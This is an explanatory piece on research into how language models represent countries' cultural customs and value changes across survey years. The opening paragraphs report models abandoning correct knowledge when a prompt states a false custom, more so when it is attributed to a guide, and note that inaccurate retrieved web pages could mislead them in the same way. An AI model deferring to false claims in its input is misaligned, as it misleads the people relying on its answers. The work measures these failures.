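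Another experiment shows that a false statement in the prompt can override a model's correct knowledge of a country's customs. Arif and colleagues named the country but added a false claim, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. In cases where the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone, Llama still gave the real custom only 25.5 percent of the time, and Gemma 17.6 percent. When the researchers blocked the models' access to the false claim, these figures rose to 88.9 and 85.7 percent.

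Attributing the false custom to a guide made the models even more likely to accept it. In products that look up cultural information before answering, an inaccurate web page could therefore undo the benefit of naming the country.

### Where a country is and where it has been

A model that places a country correctly may still be wrong about how that country's values have changed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tests this by naming both a country and the year of an earlier survey. The data go back to about 1999, and each of the 40 countries has three or four surveys.

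In 83 to 92 percent of countries, the models moved in roughly the right direction, less than 90 degrees from the real one. But most countries moved toward secular and self-expression values in this period, so a model could score well by moving every country the same way. For the ten countries with a clear and steady direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the distance. They also showed movement in four countries that had hardly changed.

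To test whether the models got the timing of the changes right, the researchers shuffled each model's steps between periods. If a model had the timing right, shuffling should have worsened its match with the real steps. It did for Gemini and, just barely, for Claude, but it made no significant difference for GPT-5.5 or Qwen.

Six countries had reversed direction at some point: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. In other cases they turned sharply at the right time but moved too little. Claude reversed Zimbabwe's direction almost exactly, but covered only 19 percent of the real distance.

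When the prompt gave no year, the models' positions matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Random errors would produce a lag even if the models' information were current, because no survey is newer than the latest. Choosing one of a country's surveys at random would put a model 1.1 to 1.2 surveys behind on average, while Claude was 0.97 behind and Gemini 0.67. Averaged over all countries, every model fit the latest survey best, so the evidence that the models lack information about how values changed is stronger than the evidence that their information is outdated.
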